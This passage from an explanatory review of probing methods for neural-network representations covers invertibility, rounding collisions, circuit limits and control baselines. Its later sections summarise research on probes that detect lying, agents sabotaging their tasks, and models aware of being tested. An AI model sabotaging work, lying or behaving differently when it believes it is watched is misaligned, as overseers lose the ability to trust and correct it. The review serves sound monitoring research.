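The exception disappears if the model adds a start token, as many do, because the tokens are then no longer all the same. Researchers can easily test their own probing code by leaving out the start token. Without it, a probe for whether there are five or fifty copies should score exactly 50%, apart from the effects of rounding.

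### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token vectors of about 5 billion pairs in each of six models. They counted any pair of vectors closer than 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last.

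Random pairs of real texts usually differ in many places, so this is a fairly easy test. In a harder one, the team took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Distances between prompts generally grew with depth, but this doesn't mean that deeper layers separate prompts more in any useful sense. Von Strauss found the same growth in Llama and Qwen models, and it largely disappeared after he divided by the average vector length.

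Nikolaou and colleagues then used the theorem to recover text. Their algorithm starts with the first token and tries candidates from the vocabulary until one produces the observed vector, then moves on to the next token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position, though. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but the team left efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

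*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore uses "invertible" only for models whose inputs someone can feasibly recover. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses the theorem to justify treating stored vectors as a lossless copy of the user's text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the model's output probabilities also identify the prompt.

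The theorem implies that the highest possible probe score is 100% for every property of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. By the same argument, we already know the information is present before any probe succeeds.

### Vectors that are almost the same

The theorem treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers. It says that two vectors differ, but not by how much, and computers round.

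Barbero and colleagues studied prompts that differ only in how many times the last token repeats. They proved that the final vectors become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, if the influence of position fades with distance. Attention averages over all the tokens, so each additional copy changes the average less.

A toy example shows how rounding turns this into a loss of information. Suppose a start token has the value 0, every later token has the value 1, and the model averages them all. With 18 later tokens the average is 18/19, or about 0.947, and with 19 it is 0.950. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, stores both as 0.949, so no later layer or probe can distinguish the two prompts.

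In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors was already close to the limit of the computer's precision at about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, and at around 300 digits it started to answer "one". That fits the theory, though they couldn't inspect Gemini's vectors. A hint to check carefully improved the answers considerably, which suggests that the information was not always gone.

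In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved that if a prompt has a fixed beginning followed by many copies of one token, the last vector approaches the vector of that token on its own. They observed this in the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 with 500 copies.

Neither result conflicts with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, whose prompts came mostly from real text and probably contained few long repetitions. But whether two particular prompts merge depends on the weights and the number format, so a researcher has to measure it in each model. Von Strauss worked out how far apart two vectors must be to survive rounding. If the rounding step is s and the vectors have d entries, each vector moves by at most √d × s/2, so two vectors stay different whenever

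distance between them > √d × s.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per vector, so two vectors more than 64 steps apart always remain distinct after rounding. When von Strauss rounded this model's stored vectors to 8 bits per entry, he found no collisions among his prompts, which came from up to 100,000 texts. At 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had also used 4-bit numbers without creating any collisions, but they rounded the weights, which gives a slightly different network, whereas rounding the vectors can merge them directly.

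Real models must give some different prompts the same vector, because there are more possible prompts than vectors. A vector of 4,096 16-bit entries has 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so prompts of 3,900 tokens already outnumber the possible vectors. Most prompts of that length are gibberish, however, and this count doesn't identify which ones collide, so it provides no twin pairs for a test.

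### Limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute

If almost all the information survives, the remaining limits are on what the model can compute. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the parity but has only a small effect on an average over a long string.

According to Jiang, Hahn proved in 2020 that self-attention cannot handle parity at every length, or brackets nested to arbitrary depth, unless the number of layers or attention heads grows with the input length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later related transformers to *threshold circuits*, in which each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some value. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input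 length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that ordinary transformers stay within this class if the precision of their numbers grows only slowly with the input length. Jiang cites a similar bound for state-space models such as Mamba, which read text one token at a time and update a running state.

These limits also apply to the probe. A linear classifier is roughly one more layer of threshold gates, and a small MLP is two or three. Adding them to a circuit with a fixed number of layers gives another circuit with a fixed number of layers. So if a problem lies outside TC⁰, a transformer and a small probe together can't solve it at every length, which also rules out the probe solving it alone. A likely example is keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, which most computer scientists believe lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

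Unlike a collision, such a limit doesn't set a score ceiling on any real test. It concerns what happens as inputs grow without end, while a dataset has a longest input. For strings of 40 bits, parity needs only 40 threshold gates, one for each possible count of ones:

parity = [count ≥ 1] − [count ≥ 2] + [count ≥ 3] − … − [count ≥ 40],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The terms cancel in pairs, leaving 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. An MLP probe with about 40 hidden units could therefore decode parity perfectly from a network that does nothing but average its input. That would be probe overreach, and no theorem about long inputs would reveal it.

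The limits also apply only to a single pass through the network. If a model writes out the running parity as it goes, later passes can read it from the text.

### Probes for parity, brackets and permutations

Jiang trained small four-layer networks, including transformers and Mamba, on three tasks of this kind, using strings of 40 tokens. The first task was to give the parity of the bits so far. The second, called S₃, was to track which of six possible arrangements three objects were in after a series of swaps and rotations. The third, called Dyck-2, was to give the current nesting depth in a string with two types of bracket.

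Linear probes read the parity from the transformer's last layer with 99.93% accuracy, and from Mamba's with 99.79%. An MLP probe raised these scores by less than 0.2 points, so the probes were not doing the counting described above. The transformer's score is consistent with Hahn's theorem because the strings were short, but the theorem predicts trouble on longer strings. When Jiang tested the networks on up to 120 tokens, the transformers handled the extra length worst on all three tasks.

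The circuit bound doesn't rule out any of the three tasks. Parity and the rearrangement of three objects are both in TC⁰, and Jiang's analysis shows that the bracket task is too. The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A network can compute it by averaging, without matching each closing bracket to its opening one, and Jiang's transformers did attend almost evenly to everything before the current token. Probes read the depth with 99.2% accuracy after a single block. Since "([" and "[(" have the same depth, this accuracy isn't evidence that the network represented the order of the open brackets.

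Jiang's paper is mainly about whether networks use what probes find. Researchers often delete the one direction in the vectors that a probe relies on, and treat a small drop in performance as a sign that the network didn't need the property. Jiang trained a new probe after each deletion. For parity in Mamba, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after, so the deletion hadn't removed parity from the vectors. This can happen if, for example, a vector holds the same answer in two entries and only one is deleted.

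A more thorough method finds a direction, deletes it, trains another probe, and repeats. The table shows how much of their above-chance accuracy the networks lost after 32 rounds, compared with the loss from deleting 32 random directions.

| Task | Network | 32 probe directions (%) | 32 random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 52 | 0 |
| Parity | Mamba | 37 | 0 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 49 | 0.4 |
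| S₃ | Mamba | 43 | 0 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 83 | 4 |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba | 56 | 3 |

The losses varied widely between training runs, especially on parity, but random directions did almost no harm. When Jiang continued until the probes failed or 100 of the 128 directions were gone, most networks lost over 90% of their accuracy above chance on parity and S₃. Deleting a single direction had cost them at most 4.9%. (An appendix gives single-direction losses of 19% and 32% on parity, which are hard to reconcile with that figure.)

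One Mamba network trained on parity was an exception. After 23 deletions in its last layer, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing, yet the network still solved the task. Normally, only a rescaling of the vector and a linear output come after a network's last layer. That output is almost a linear probe itself, so Jiang's probes had probably missed something that the network could still use.

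## 2025 and 2026: the controls used on language models instead

People probe language models for properties such as a city's location or whether an answer is a lie. For most of these properties, no theorem provides twin pairs, so researchers run the same probe on a weaker system, such as a network with random weights or a list of fixed word vectors, and see how much of the score remains.

### Random networks as a baseline

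*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found points in its brain whose readings seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should likewise try their methods on networks that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for. For probes, it trains one on the real network and one on each of B copies with random weights, then calculates

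p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first experiment used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes had to tell positive sentences from negative ones using the average of a layer's vectors. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but never significantly better than on the random copies. By the usual 5% standard, at least five of the 100 copies did at least as well as the trained network at each layer. Even a random network gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, so the probe can learn for itself which words go with good reviews. The test may also have been too weak to detect a modest difference, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat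 the random copies.

Another experiment separated the information in a model's embeddings (the word vectors at the input) from what its layers add. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes can read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's vectors. *The Dead Salmons* repeated this on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and on 100 copies that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in every layer after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that.

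A gap of 25 standard deviations can be a modest difference in R², because the standard deviation measures only how much the random copies differ from one another. If it were 0.004, for example, the gap would be 0.1. The random blocks also damaged the information they received. A network whose layers passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45, well above the random copies, without computing anything about geography. To show that the layers add something, the trained model also has to score higher than its own embeddings.

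The paper lists other baselines, such as randomising one block at a time or using a partly trained network, and says that each tests something different. Another of its baselines, randomly rotating the vectors, wouldn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because a probe retrained on the rotated vectors can rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

Other methods can also give misleading results on random networks. Sparse autoencoders break a vector down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who applied them to random transformers and found features that looked interpretable. It also cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) on causal abstraction, in which researchers match parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If they allow any nonlinear map between the two, they can find a match even in a random network.

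### What word associations already contain

The score of 0.45 from embeddings suggests that plain word vectors contain a good deal of geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much, using the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released. Its simplest baseline averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name.

A second baseline used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article and so for each place or person. The table gives results for the items that have such a vector.

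| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
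| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The words that appear together vary by region. For instance, eastern place names have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while western place names have vectors closer to the names of American universities.

Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates. They do match on R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places that Pythia puts on the wrong continent can probably cancel out its better accuracy on the rest. The article vectors also have an advantage, which Barenholtz acknowledges, because each one belongs to a known person or place. A language model given only a name must produce the same vector for two people who share it.

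R² is also a poor way to distinguish a map from a list of countries. Predicting that each place lies at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is the score ceiling calculation with countries as the classes, and every model in the table scores below these values. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true latitudes, compared with 0.07 for GloVe.

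Barenholtz then tested whether the language models' scores depend on information that the static vectors also contain. Barenholtz fitted a linear map to predict each language-model vector from the static vector for the same item, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. On Llama-2, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for the coordinates, depending on the static vectors used, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death.

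Two controls tested other explanations for the drop in scores. One removed the same share of the variation along random directions, to check whether any removal of that size would lower the scores as much. The other repeated the removal with static vectors assigned to the wrong items. Neither changed the scores much, so the language models and the static vectors share the information that the probe relies on.

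However, that shared information may be mostly about countries and centuries. When Barenholtz removed only what a linear map could predict from the country, R² for the coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe on Llama-2 could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the rest of the static information lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, while a random removal of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

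The static baseline also exposes a weakness in a control used in research on emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters' emotions without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the word. Barenholtz used similar stories written by another model, and averaged static vectors distinguished each of twelve emotions from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. Even without the banned words, a story can still contain related ones, such as "funeral" and "tears" in a sad story.

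### When the baseline also succeeds

These results do not show that the trained models lack the properties. If a baseline scores as well as the model, the model's score could have come from something simpler, but it may not have. *The Dead Salmons* makes this point about parts of speech, where a linear probe can already read much of the information from the embeddings, and even random layers preserve it. Barenholtz likewise does not claim that language models have no internal model of the world. Trained embeddings are also part of a language model, so the model learned any geographic information in them, even if its layers did not compute it.

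Unlike a collision, then, a successful baseline leaves the question open, and answering it takes evidence other than the probe's score.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) propose reversing the probe to predict the vector from the properties. The score, the reverse R², is the share of the vector's variance that the properties explain. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, an untrained network about 100 units wide was already enough for nearly perfect decoding. With 1,024 units, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to report the coordinates, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. Ordinary probes scored 1.00 on both trained networks.

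They then tested image networks rather than language models, using drawings of people and animals whose positions they had set. DINOv3, a trained network, had an ordinary R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18, compared with 0.33 and 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. Positions therefore explain a small part of the variance in DINOv3's vectors, but a much larger part than in the random network's. The highest reverse R² that any linear prediction from the twelve position coordinates could have reached was about 0.61.

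The random network's 0.33 came from a probe with a fixed penalty on large weights. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the score doubled to 0.66. Anyone comparing a trained network with a random one should therefore tune the probe separately for each, or the baseline may look weaker than it is.

A low reverse score shows only that the chosen properties don't dominate the vector. The network may still represent them precisely in a few directions and use them.

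### Probes that look for lies

These controls matter most when people rely on a probe to catch a model deceiving them. Such probes can be effective. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either Kimi K3, used as a monitor, or the agent's own reports. The probe's lead over Kimi K3 was largest on one agent, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

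It is less clear what such probes detect. Many are trained on examples in which the prompt instructs a model to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in such probes' performance, while the training data explained 2.5%. The paper suggests that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but they may only detect the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted responses that made no claim about the answer, so the model never lied, and probes still separated the two instructions.

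von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a broader set of controls. They asked three language models factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted any statement that contradicted the assistant's answer as a lie. In this first test, the system prompt gives away the label, so a probe could score perfectly before the model had written a word. They therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

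Two further tests put truth in conflict with something that usually accompanies it. In one, examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the other, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the prompt asked for square brackets, and the answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe ranked the false answers as more truthful.

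| How the probe was built | Separate prompts | Same prompt | False answer likelier | False answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| From the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| From true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| From simple facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
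| From simple facts and orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data included questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer, so obedience no longer correlated with truth. Its score of 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence than its perfect scores on the last two tests, which the researchers themselves call unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove those correlates.

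Their controls don't remove differences in wording. In one example, the assistant's answer begins "The overwhelming evidence and expert consensus confirm", while the conspiracy theorist's begins "It's obvious that the government faked". The wording stays the same when both answers follow the same prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the assistant's tone. The new probe is less likely to have learned this because it was trained on plain facts, but tone could still affect its score. Running averaged static vectors on the answers alone would show how well wording distinguishes the two speakers.

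The "Did you lie?" probe's results on Gemma 4, another language model, are direct evidence of at least one more correlate. The probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for specific correlates but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further correlates probably remain.

### Probes that look for awareness of being tested

A model that can detect tests might behave better during them than in ordinary use. Researchers look for this awareness by training probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, but the two also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately on Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt below.

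| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe says "test" (%) | Paired probe says "test" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real users' first messages | Use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same kind of messages, rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had clearly learned the format. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user messages and removed answers that the rewriting had accidentally added. Rewriting the messages in a formal tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect on the standard probe.

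The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because the source of the text still predicts the label. Both kinds of "use" prompt came from one collection of user messages, ShareGPT, and neither kind of "test" prompt did. The 100% on dialogue openings makes it more plausible that the probe relied on the source, because the first line of a conversation contains little to show that it belongs to a test. Devbunova describes these openings as only an approximation of a test. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test, which also suggests that the probes hadn't learned a general concept of testing.

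Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided training on differences in format. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that said the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the probe at the best layer separated real users' messages from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7. A control with random probes suggested that an arbitrary direction in the vectors would not do the same. But the test prompts still differed in topic and format, and the probe's direction could line up with either difference even if a random direction would not.

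Their better evidence comes from pushing the vectors along the probe's direction, which made models more likely to say they were being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This connects the direction to what the models say about tests, but it doesn't show that the benchmark score came from awareness.

### Keeping the text identical up to the probe

Researchers who remove correlates one at a time will miss any they don't think of. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) states a more general rule for probes that try to detect whether a model has seen a text in training: someone with only the text should be unable to guess its label better than chance. Braun points out that only random assignment ensures this exactly, and cites an earlier probe that had an AUC of 0.70 on a benchmark whose "seen" and "unseen" texts came from different periods, but only 0.54 and 0.52 in tests where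 both came from the same dataset.

Causal masking lets researchers meet this rule for lies too, since two texts with the same beginning have the same vectors until they diverge. They could proceed as follows:

1. Give a model a prompt under which it sometimes lies, sample many answers, and label each one as honest or a lie.
2. Pair each lie with an honest answer that has the same tokens up to some point.
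3. Probe the last shared token. As with other twin pairs, a deterministic probe scores 50% unless there is a leak or a mistake.
4. Move the probe forward one token at a time, and compare its score with that of a classifier that sees only the text so far.

Suppose half the prompts lead to lies 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A probe that detects only the kind of prompt can score 90% across the whole dataset before the answer begins, but it scores 50% on the pairs. The probe is useful for forecasting how often the model lies, but its 90% score doesn't show that it can detect a particular lie.

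In the fourth step, both answers share the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain a higher score, but the new words still can, so the comparison with a text-only classifier matters. Balancing the questions so that "yes" is the lie as often as "no" also helps. The method produces no pairs from prompts under which the model always lies or never does.

To check a probe for awareness of testing, researchers could collect real users' messages, record the model's vectors for them, and only then randomly choose half to serve as a benchmark. Nothing in the messages could reveal which half was chosen, so a probe that reliably beat 50% on new messages would have to be using a leak.

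The table compares this check with the other controls.

| Control | What stays the same | What fault it can catch | Proof or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The network, its vectors and the type of probe | A probe that can memorise its answers | Estimate |
| Fully random network | The architecture, texts and labels | Crediting training with information already in the input | Estimate |
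| Trained embeddings, random later layers | The same, plus the embeddings | Crediting the layers with what the embeddings hold | Estimate |
| Static word vectors | The texts, labels and type of probe | Mistaking word associations for something more | Estimate |
| Reverse prediction | The network and the chosen properties | Treating a minor part of the vector as its main content | Estimate |
| Prompts that separate a property from a correlate | Whatever the researcher has matched | Reliance on that correlate | Estimate |
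| Identical text up to the probe | Everything the model has read so far | Leaks, and scores that depend only on the shared text | Proof that the score on pairs must be 50% |
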